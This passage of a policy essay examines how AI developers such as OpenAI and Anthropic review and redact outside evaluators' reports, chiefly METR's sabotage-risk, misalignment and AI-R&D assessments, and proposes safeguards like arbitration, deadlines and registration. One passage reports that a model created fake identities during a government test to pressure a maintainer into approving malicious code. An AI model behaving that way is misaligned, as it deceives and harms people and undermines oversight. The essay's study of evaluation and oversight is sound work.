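Reviewers could still use the list to settle four of the six items in the invented draft without judging the findings, which is a large improvement on a definition that covers any nonpublic information. But the two disputed items, the separate failure rates and the resemblance between the training questions and the test, are the team's evidence that the risk report misled its readers. Hard cases in statistics can involve any kind of result, whereas those involving model weights are likely to be mostly about the findings a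 developer would most like to remove. The choice of who decides these cases therefore matters more than it does in a statistical office.

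## What AI developers have done with review rights so far

AI developers have usually decided these cases themselves. METR has described its publication terms in several engagements since August 2025, so outsiders can see what developers asked for and removed. Over fifteen months, the developers largely gave up approving METR's conclusions but kept control of the evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

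### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved the text. Because a communications team looks after the company's reputation, OpenAI could have objected on almost any ground, whereas a legal team alone might have looked only for secrets.

METR had studied the model's reasoning traces, or chains of thought. It also had OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", on which a developer confirms facts the evaluator relies on but cannot check for itself.

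On the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had come out of the report:

- further details and exact wording from the checklist;
- some longer extracts from the reasoning traces;
- some background on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August.

According to Sato, none of this changed METR's conclusions or tone, and the review was reasonable for a public report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That fairly describes voluntary research, but many readers would still have treated the report as an independent check.

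The reasoning extracts were probably the greatest loss to other researchers, who can't tell from a short extract whether a model usually reasons that way. METR's report also included a note on its independence, with the same assurance that the cuts had made no difference. But OpenAI had to approve the note along with everything else. METR may well have been right, but readers would have had more reason to believe the assurance if it hadn't needed OpenAI's approval.

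### Anthropic's request for comments on its cuts

Two months later, Anthropic tried a different arrangement. It had written a report on the sabotage risk of two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model could contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR the full text, the redacted version it planned to publish, and a critique by an internal Anthropic team. It asked METR to comment publicly on both the redactions and the report's argument.

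METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four points on which Anthropic wanted its opinion:

1. the nature and extent of the cuts;
2. whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them;
3. whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
4. whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

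METR found that the cuts were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The cut material concerned how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the status of some internal research. METR accepted that publishing this material could plausibly have helped competitors and would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

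METR did ask for one improvement, a summary of the redacted text on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. The final report described the kind of evidence Anthropic had shared, which included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The figure itself was not published. METR said the only redactions that affected its assessment were this material and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

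Of METR's engagements, this one comes closest to giving readers a reason to trust a redaction, because someone outside the company read the redacted passages and told the public whether they mattered. But Anthropic made the final decisions, and METR could not publish the company's answers to its own assurance checklist.

#### How a review changes before readers see it

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms by revising its report and others in conversation, and METR had added a few new ones. The number of issues fell without anyone suppressing criticism, and the public got a better report from Anthropic. But people who read only the published review would think Anthropic's original report was stronger than it was.

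METR handled this differently in 2026, when Anthropic revised a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March. It recommended reading the first review because it gave METR's opinion of the report as Anthropic originally sent it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* records that Anthropic had again shared an unredacted text.

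Unfavourable reviews have also become public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February account of the risks from automating its own research and judged that the account did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it.

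The same review exposed a gap in the practice of commenting on redactions. Anthropic's account drew heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, but gave readers only summaries of them. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence, because Anthropic had not put forward any specific redactions for comment. Readers can see that something is missing when a paragraph is blacked out, but they have no such sign when a company never writes the paragraph.

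### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

In May 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company had given METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. None of the companies had a right to approve the report. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on arrangements under which it had submitted certain reports for approval.

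The work went through four stages.

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote the public report.
4. METR sent all four companies a courtesy draft a week before publication.

A company could leave silently at any time until it approved the release of its information in the second stage. It could not wait to see the public draft before leaving this way, but it could first read METR's private report about itself, which contained the material most likely to embarrass it.

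If a fifth company had joined, received a damning private report and left, the public report would have looked exactly as it does now, with conclusions drawn from the companies that stayed. A leak would also have been unlikely. When METR studies an unreleased model, it tells only the researchers directly involved who the developer is, and they use codenames (METR, 2026). This is sensible security, but if a company can also leave without any public notice, its withdrawal is almost impossible to detect.

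METR said publicly that the companies "had no editorial control", according to posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies did not control METR's conclusions or wording, but they did control the evidence. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It told readers about a cut only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The claim in its redaction statement that nothing else important was missing therefore depends on what METR considered important.

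#### The unflattering claims METR left out

METR depends on the companies for access, and it was unusually open in saying that this had influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

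Careful researchers drop claims that are both weak and beside the point. But METR mentions these omissions in a passage about its relationships with companies, which suggests that weakness and irrelevance weren't its only reasons. It also matters whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard, and it doesn't mention dropping any.

The missing comparisons may have been a greater loss to readers. If one company's monitoring missed 5% of an AI agent's forbidden actions and another's missed 40%, an industry report could accurately say that monitoring is imperfect. But customers choosing between the two companies, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, would need each company's figure.

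METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is direct evidence for critics' argument that seeing a paper before publication lets a data holder influence it, even without a veto. METR left out claims without any company having to ask, and readers know about the omissions only because METR volunteered them.

### The terms announced in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment. According to its later reports, the approach gives METR the right to tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. In May, by contrast, a company could remove supporting details without any note to readers if METR thought the loss unimportant.

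Anthropic announced its own terms the next day and promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 reports that the company gave up any veto over these publications. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

Anthropic kept the power to redact material in agreed categories, such as information that could help malicious actors or competitors, and it decides for itself what falls within them.

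Some work continued under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. The three METR reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and said that none of their conclusions had changed.

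METR published a review of a different section of the same risk report on 5 November. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and its redactions removed most of the best evidence from the accompanying assessment. The first review had fewer redactions, although Anthropic had more power over it. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report for that review, which they described as fairly lightweight, while the November team had seen far more material that Anthropic wanted to protect. An evaluator with deeper access will usually face more redactions, so a text with few or none may only mean that the evaluator learned little.

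### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

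According to Brinsa, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

#### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a category as broad as Facebook's definition of confidential information in its agreement with researchers. METR had better protection than Facebook's researchers in one respect, because it could announce the redactions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below roughly matches METR's main conclusions with the kinds of evidence Anthropic removed.

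| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined benchmark score | Key intermediate measures |
| What explains the change? | AI, for perhaps 80% of it; faster growth in training compute played no part | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Could progress speed up further? | METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

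Readers can partly test the first conclusion. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the published scores alone cannot show that progress has doubled. METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic removed, and even then it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

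The second and third conclusions are harder to test because readers have to rely on METR for details they can't see. They would need to know how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and when, to judge whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and which bottlenecks METR considered to judge whether progress will slow.

METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. METR's own team was not unanimous on the headline figure. Readers could have relied on METR to report a simple count, but they needed to see ambiguous evidence to judge whether they agreed with METR's reading of it. Cotra wrote of METR's earlier report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that a careful reader's interpretation was "about as good as mine". For the November assessment, readers outside Anthropic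 and METR didn't have enough of the evidence to interpret it that well.

METR also found it hard to describe some of the cuts without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Redaction statements that are more useful to readers may also reveal more of the removed material.

#### A check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

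The company may have had a practical reason. But outsiders have few ways to track from year to year how seriously a developer takes safety, and the division of computing power could be one of them. A promise not to veto publication does not help when the developer can end the enquiry first, as Apotex did with its drug trials. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been planned and dropped.

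#### The public and private versions of the August report

METR could also compare one of Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR read a fuller version. According to Brinsa, the public text said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's main indicators, and got 1.97.

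At 1.97 times the old rate, twelve months of work produces as much progress as 23.6 months did before, compared with 24 months at exactly twice the rate. The public statement was true of the central estimate, and Anthropic's belief that this estimate was probably too high counts in its favour. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could as easily have assumed 1.3 as 1.97, and would not have learned that Anthropic thought the speedup might have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

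The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could have removed passages from METR's work on the grounds that they were non-public, but it evidently chose not to. This is some of the best evidence that the company does not simply redact whatever embarrasses it. It is also a reason to want outsiders to read private risk reports, because no one reading only the public report could have noticed the difference. Outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence Anthropic did remove contained anything more embarrassing.

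#### Anthropic's answer to Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White gave a single explanation for all the redactions, that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue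 to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but said this did not stop Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, because a competitor can learn from a published training method but not from a document that stays with a committee. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since politicians and their staff are not used to guarding a company's research secrets, but White did not make that argument. If Anthropic also refuses the confidential request, it will need a different reason from the one it gave for not publishing.

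### Other evaluators and government institutes

Not everyone who works with AI developers gets the terms METR has. Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but it told Reuters that it keeps a right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

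OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are better as written than METR's November terms, which gave Anthropic a unilateral right to redact. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable, and Transluce can appeal against a redaction, though not to an outside body. But OpenAI announced these assessments only in November 2026, and the wording of a contract is weak evidence of how a company will behave when it dislikes a result.

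Government institutes, unlike private evaluators, can warn ministers without publishing anything. One of these, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests advanced models and works with both METR and Anthropic. At least one awkward result from its tests has become public. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test by the institute to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

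Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the episode does not show what the institute could have published if the company had objected. Cooperating with one public body also does not guarantee that another will see the evidence. White refused to give Byrne's committee the unredacted assessment, and in the same letter cited Anthropic's work with the institute as part of a valued partnership with the UK government.

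### Whether access depends on review rights

METR did not see the most where companies had the strongest powers over publication, although that is what we would expect if access depended on a veto. Developers and some of their critics agree, however, that companies would refuse access if they had no control over what evaluators publish.

| Engagement | What METR could study | The company's powers over publication |
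|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning traces and checklist answers | Approval of the whole report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought and private information | Redaction of its own information; silent exit |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | One internal risk report | Veto; redaction of any part |
| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, forecasts and interviews | Redaction of non-public information |

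Developers do not always require a veto before they give an evaluator access. In the Frontier Risk Report, four of the largest developers accepted an evaluation they could not veto, and METR said it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in previous engagements. By contrast, Anthropic had a veto over the misalignment review but gave access to only one document.

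The comparison has weaknesses. Trust grows as an evaluator and a company work together, and Anthropic published its October terms after publicly promising to strengthen outside assessment. Either the trust or the promise could have increased access regardless of the review rights. METR had already started its research-speed work in August, two months before Anthropic announced those terms. The table also leaves out any company that refused to take part or left silently, and a demand for control might have ended the talks in those cases.

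The evidence on redaction points the other way. The companies in the May and November engagements gave up the veto but kept control of their non-public information, and in May they also had the silent exit. No engagement in the table gave METR both deep access and an unrestricted right to publish what it saw. In November, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data, but also made the heaviest redactions.

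In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement by AI), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He also supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

This bargain is reasonable if Anthropic would otherwise hide the same evidence from METR too. In that case, the public would see no more than it does now, and METR's verdict would be less well informed. But a developer can describe any redaction as a condition of access, even one it would have dropped if the evaluator had insisted. The evaluator could find out only by refusing the redaction and risking the whole engagement.

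Few evaluators can take that risk. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it does not need the companies' money, but it does need their models, data and staff. Bot Mutiny reports that in November METR warned readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer that gives up its review rights keeps the influence that comes from controlling access, so it has less to lose than the argument about access suggests.

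METR's reports on these engagements describe access to models, chains of thought, documents and staff, but not to weights. A developer might demand stronger review rights before giving researchers access to weights. Even under its October terms, Anthropic normally doesn't share its models' architecture with METR, and anyone who can inspect a model's weights directly can work out much of the architecture from the number and size of its parameter blocks. Researchers would need either an exception to that rule or a secure system that let them run experiments on the weights without seeing how they are arranged.

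## Safeguards against censorship and how well each works

A developer that keeps the right to remove material from a paper can still accept limits on what it may remove, how long its review may take and who settles disputes. Most of these limits respond to problems that have already occurred in medicine, government or AI. A determined data holder can evade any one of them, so researchers need several at once.

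### A closed list of grounds

A closed list names everything the data holder may remove. It would have settled the question that led the Princeton team to give up on Facebook's data. The EU's rules on platform data come close to a closed list, since they let a company object to a request on only two grounds.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests what a list for AI might contain. It recommends being as open as possible but withholding datasets with safety-critical information, test results that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. It doesn't include trade secrets, and the evaluator decides what to withhold. But the post doesn't discuss developers' review rights, so a developer could endorse all of it and still demand a veto.

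A data holder can most easily get round a closed list by wording one of its items broadly. In the invented example, "information about training data" would cover the sentence reporting that the developer had trained its model on questions like those in the test, even though the phrase sounds specific. The contract should therefore include a second list, of things that are never confidential, and specify that this list takes precedence when something falls under both.

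A developer can also withhold material from the researchers, so that there is nothing to cut at review. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to describe what the auditors could not examine and why, including any refusal of access. The evidence would still be missing, but readers would know that the developer had refused to provide it.

### A deadline that cannot restart

A deadline lets researchers publish once it has passed, whatever the data holder thinks of the paper. The best-tested example is Google's 90-day rule for disclosing software flaws. Betty Dong had no such deadline to protect her while Boots spent years sending complaints about her thyroid study.

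The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI limits how long developers can delay publication of outside evaluators' findings. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to let outside evaluators study models they have released. They may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

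Thirty business days is six weeks, a large part of some models' time on the market. The exception lets a developer argue that its own worst failures are too dangerous to publish. The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will see a model's weights.

A holder that dislikes a deadline will try to restart it, perhaps by calling the first draft incomplete or demanding a new review after each revision. The contract can prevent this by starting the review period when the researchers send the first draft and giving the holder only the remaining days to check later changes. The deadline should permit publication without requiring it, so that if the developer's reviewer is ill and misses a dangerous prompt, the researchers can still leave it out.

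### Written reasons for each cut

When the House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain its cuts to METR's assessment, the company gave one reason for all of them, so readers could not tell which cuts protected a training method and which removed a forecast. Requiring a separate reason for each cut would give the researchers something specific to dispute.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as secrecy allows, developers must say what kind of material they removed and justify removing it. They must also keep the full text for five years. The law does not apply these requirements when a developer cuts material from outside researchers' papers.

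Brundage and colleagues would go further by recording the company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record. Readers could then see what the company objected to and how the auditors dealt with it. This should discourage weak objections, because a company might not want the public to read that it tried to remove a failure rate to protect its sales.

However, a developer can meet a requirement to give reasons without explaining anything, by writing "commercially sensitive" next to forty passages. A reason is useful if the developer explains who would use the passage and how, for example that a competitor could copy the order of training stages and save several months of experiments. Someone still has to judge whether the reason is true.

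### An independent person who reads the full text

An arbitrator reads the disputed passage, the data holder's reason for cutting it and the researchers' reply, then decides whether it stays. Transluce can appeal against OpenAI's cuts, but not to an outsider. In 2025, METR could comment on Anthropic's cuts but could not reverse them. The Information Commissioner, who was independent of the UK government and could overrule it, ordered it to release its full report on shale gas.

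Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for disputes over redactions until a standard-setting body exists to handle them. They propose modelling that body on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body would have many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove them, so that no single industry or government controlled it.

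The arbitrator should rule only on whether material is confidential. In the invented example, the arbitrator would decide whether the sentence about training questions fell within the list of confidential items, and leave the researchers and their critics to debate whether the 30% failure rate was correct. Otherwise the developer could use arbitration to challenge any result it disliked.

A suitable arbitrator may be hard to find, because the arbitrator needs to understand how developers train models, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The contract should name the arbitrator before anyone knows the results, since each side will otherwise look for someone who already agrees with it.

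A developer could also overwhelm the arbitrator with disputes. If it contests 100 passages and each takes two hours to settle, one arbitrator would need 200 hours, or five full-time weeks. Charging the developer for each requested cut that the arbitrator rejects would discourage this, though a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may be willing to pay. A limit on the number of disputes would be harder for a rich company to get around, but it might leave a real secret unprotected in a long report.

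### Redaction statements

A redaction statement warns readers that a paper may be incomplete. None of the papers in the Danish study of drug trials mentioned the sponsor's powers, but METR's recent reports describe their redactions.

A data holder can weaken a statement about cuts to a paper by reviewing it along with the paper, as OpenAI did with METR's note in 2025. Researchers should be able to publish the statement without approval, as long as it does not reveal the removed material. It should give the number of cuts, their approximate length and the reason for each, rather than the researchers' opinion that nothing important is missing, because they may need the holder's permission for their next study.

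Cotra thinks outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions as little as possible. Readers of a redaction statement still have to trust that judgement, but they can see how much they are relying on it.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the company could publish a summary of the audit, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. This would protect secrets well, but the company would write the text that most people read, and a summary can be fair overall while putting the worst result in its last paragraph. Researchers who want to keep their freedom to publish should write the summary themselves.

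### Public registration

If researchers register a study before it starts, outsiders can notice when the results never appear. Each company in METR's 2026 exercise could leave without the public knowing, and registration would have exposed any that did. Registration would also have revealed the planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power, even if METR had not mentioned it.

Medical journal editors have long required researchers to register clinical trials, and economists have a similar registry, the AEA RCT Registry, run by the American Economic Association. In one entry, a team studying trust in research registered a plan to survey about 2,000 economists, 2,000 journalists and 1,500 members of the public. The published paper leaves out the journalists and explains that only 184 responded. The reason was innocent, but a reader who compared the paper with the plan would have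 known to look for an explanation. The registry also keeps a history of changes, so the team cannot change the plan without leaving a record.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. They accept that an audit's scope will often have to stay private, but think the public needs to know who did the work, when, why and how. A registry of agreements could also record the developer's review rights and its right to end the study.

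A registry entry for an unreleased model could itself reveal a secret, so the registry could publish the names of the developer and the evaluator immediately and unseal the rest on a fixed date. A developer might still avoid the registry by running informal pilot studies and registering only the one that seemed likely to go well. To prevent this, the registry's rules would have to treat any access to non-public material as the start of a study.

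Registration also makes volunteering riskier for a company. If five companies register and four appear in the report, readers will suspect the fifth of hiding something, although it may have left over a contract or a staff shortage. Some companies might have stayed out of METR's exercise if they couldn't withdraw silently. Letting the departing company publish its reason would reduce this risk only a little, since a company with a bad result would also give a harmless reason.

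### Depositing the full report with a regulator

Researchers could send the full report to a regulator on the day they send it to the developer. The regulator would then have seen anything the developer later removed. Anthropic refused to give Liam Byrne's committee METR's unredacted assessment. If a regulator had held a copy, the committee could have asked it whether the redactions hid anything serious.

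ISED describes three audiences for evaluation results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who need details to fix their models. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with the full report always going to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. Without the full report, directors may not learn that their company's risk report is wrong.

Parts of the EU system resemble this safeguard. Developers that sign the code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each model it covers, and may remove sensitive details from the version they publish. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), some people read the AI Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. But a developer's report to a regulator can differ from the evaluator's own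 report. In the invented example, the developer's report would give a failure rate of 2% and the evaluator's would give 30%.

The weakness of this safeguard is that the regulator may do nothing. It may lack the staff to read a technical report, or be reluctant to embarrass a company that its government wants to attract. A developer can also keep damaging material out of the report by telling evaluators about it only in conversation. A regulator that holds the secrets of every major developer is also an attractive target for thieves. The deposit is most useful when the regulator must reply within a set time, even if only to say that it sees no need to act.

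### Protection against losing access

Even researchers who can publish freely may soften a paper to keep their access. METR and users of England's pupil database are familiar with this pressure. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, listed lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

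A company can easily retaliate even against researchers who use only the public version of its model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that these researchers need accounts, which the company can restrict. One response is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal language that developers can adopt, and recommends a central organisation to pass reports of flaws to every company affected. The EU's code of practice includes a safe harbour under which developers that sign the code may not retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

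A safe harbour is much less useful to researchers who need model weights. It stops a developer from suing them or closing their account, but does not oblige the developer to work with them again. A developer unhappy with a paper could let the team's contract expire and choose a friendlier team. It could also keep the contract but answer questions slowly. It would be hard to prove that either was a punishment.

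Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, told the Stanford workshop that real examples of deterred research would help win legal protection. Such examples are hard to collect because the people with the best ones often still depend on the company involved.

Fixed-term access would help protect the current study. The developer could suspend access for a security breach, but not because of a result, and the researchers could publish what they had already found even if access ended early. Protecting the next study requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to seek out auditors who will favour them. A regulator or an independent fund that assigned evaluators would do more, because a team would not lose its next project by annoying the developer.

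### Disclosure rules and readers' trust

Journals can require authors to disclose a data holder's review rights even when the journals cannot change the contract. The American Economic Association's disclosure policy requires authors to state whether another party had the right to review the paper before it circulated. In their recommendations, the medical journal editors ask authors to explain the sponsor's role and any restrictions on submitting the work for publication, and advise them against agreements that interfere with their ability to publish independently.

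In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) tested how readers respond to such disclosures. They surveyed academic economists and 1,500 members of the US public. Each respondent read about a finding, rated how much they believed it, learned about a randomly chosen conflict of interest, and reported how much this changed their trust.

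| What respondents learned about the data | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| They were public | +4% |
| They belonged to a private organisation | −20% |
| They belonged to a private organisation and the result suited it | −27% |
| The company that provided them had waived its right to review the paper | +12% |
| The company that provided them had kept a right to review the results | −52% |

The right to review reduced trust more than paying the author did. In a separate scenario, trust fell by 44% when respondents learned that a company with a stake in the results had paid the author $1 million in consulting fees. The two scenarios described different findings, so the comparison is rough.

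The percentages are also less exact than they look, because respondents chose from seven phrases that Barrios and colleagues converted into numbers. "Somewhat" counted as a change of 20% and "seriously" as 50%. A fall of 52% therefore means roughly that the average respondent's trust was seriously reduced. A rise of 12% is equivalent to 60% of respondents saying that the waiver somewhat increased their trust and the rest saying that it made no difference.

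Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others responded, and people who worry about conflicts may have been more likely to respond. Barrios and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared economists with the public on scientific findings. Respondents may also have felt that the new information was supposed to change the first rating they had just given. The team's registry entry describes a follow-up, due to finish in March 2026, in which each of 20,878 people sees one scenario and gives one rating.

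Some of the distrust seems justified. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. But sponsors also choose questions and pay salaries, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of their right to review drafts. The headline trust results also don't distinguish a veto from a right to comment. A developer that asks only for a courtesy draft might lose as much trust as one that can block the paper, which would be unfair and would give it less reason to settle for the weaker right.

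Even so, the experiment suggests that a data holder can make favourable results more convincing by waiving review. Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* (2025) reports that the team wants conflicted papers to carry less weight in literature reviews, academic promotions and court. If they did, a developer with a veto would benefit less from a favourable study.

Disclosure depends on honest authors and alert editors. Only 2% of the economists in the survey thought their profession disclosed conflicts appropriately. A data holder can also avoid the disclosure rule by making its review informal. If researchers send it drafts to stay on good terms, not because a contract requires it, they can truthfully state that nobody had a right to review the paper. Journals could close this gap by asking who saw the draft and what changed afterwards.

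AI evaluations are often published on a website without going through a journal. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard partly makes up for this by covering disclosure of who the evaluator is, what they examined, how their access was limited and what constraints they faced on publication. Brundage and colleagues want funders to support independent checks of whether published assessments meet the standard. SB 53 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply without revealing whether it could veto publication.

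#### Gaps in the guidance for evaluators

The main international guidance does not settle how much say a developer should have over publication. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, around the time it met in Seoul in July 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). *Best Practice* explains how to choose, design and run automated tests. It does not cover how to interpret results and has no section on publication or developers' review rights, so an evaluator could follow it closely and produce an excellent test without anyone outside the company learning of it.

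The guidance mentions that the EU's code requires evaluations to be reproducible. This requirement could help researchers argue against heavy cuts, although a developer might reply that another evaluator with the same access could reproduce the work.

Experts may eventually agree on more. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, and its authors were already using that review in a Delphi survey. In this method, experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The survey was still under way when the paper came out in June, so it had not yet established any consensus, including on publication.

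### A model procedure for research on weights

The following procedure combines these safeguards for a team with access to a model's weights. Before the work starts, the developer and the team agree on the two lists, name an arbitrator and a deputy, and register the study with its review terms. The contract sets how long access will last and preserves the team's right to publish if the developer ends access early.

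Day 0 is the Monday on which the team submits its draft.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team sends the full draft to a few named reviewers at the developer, the arbitrator and the regulator. The registry announces that a draft exists and will appear by day 21. |
| 1–10 | The developer sends factual comments and, separately, any cuts it wants. For each cut it cites an item on the list and explains who could use the passage to cause harm. |
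| 10 | The developer's right to object ends. |
| 11 | The team accepts or disputes each cut, and sends the disputes to the arbitrator. |
| 12–18 | The arbitrator rules on each dispute. If time runs out, only passages that someone could follow to cause harm stay out. |
| 19 | The team sends the final text and its redaction statement to the developer, for information only. |
| 21 | The team publishes the paper. The developer may publish a reply. |
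| 90 | The team publishes any prompts it held back, unless the arbitrator finds that they still work and would be dangerous. In that case the team announces that the fault is still open. |
| 365 | The arbitrator reviews the remaining cuts and restores any that no longer protect a secret. |

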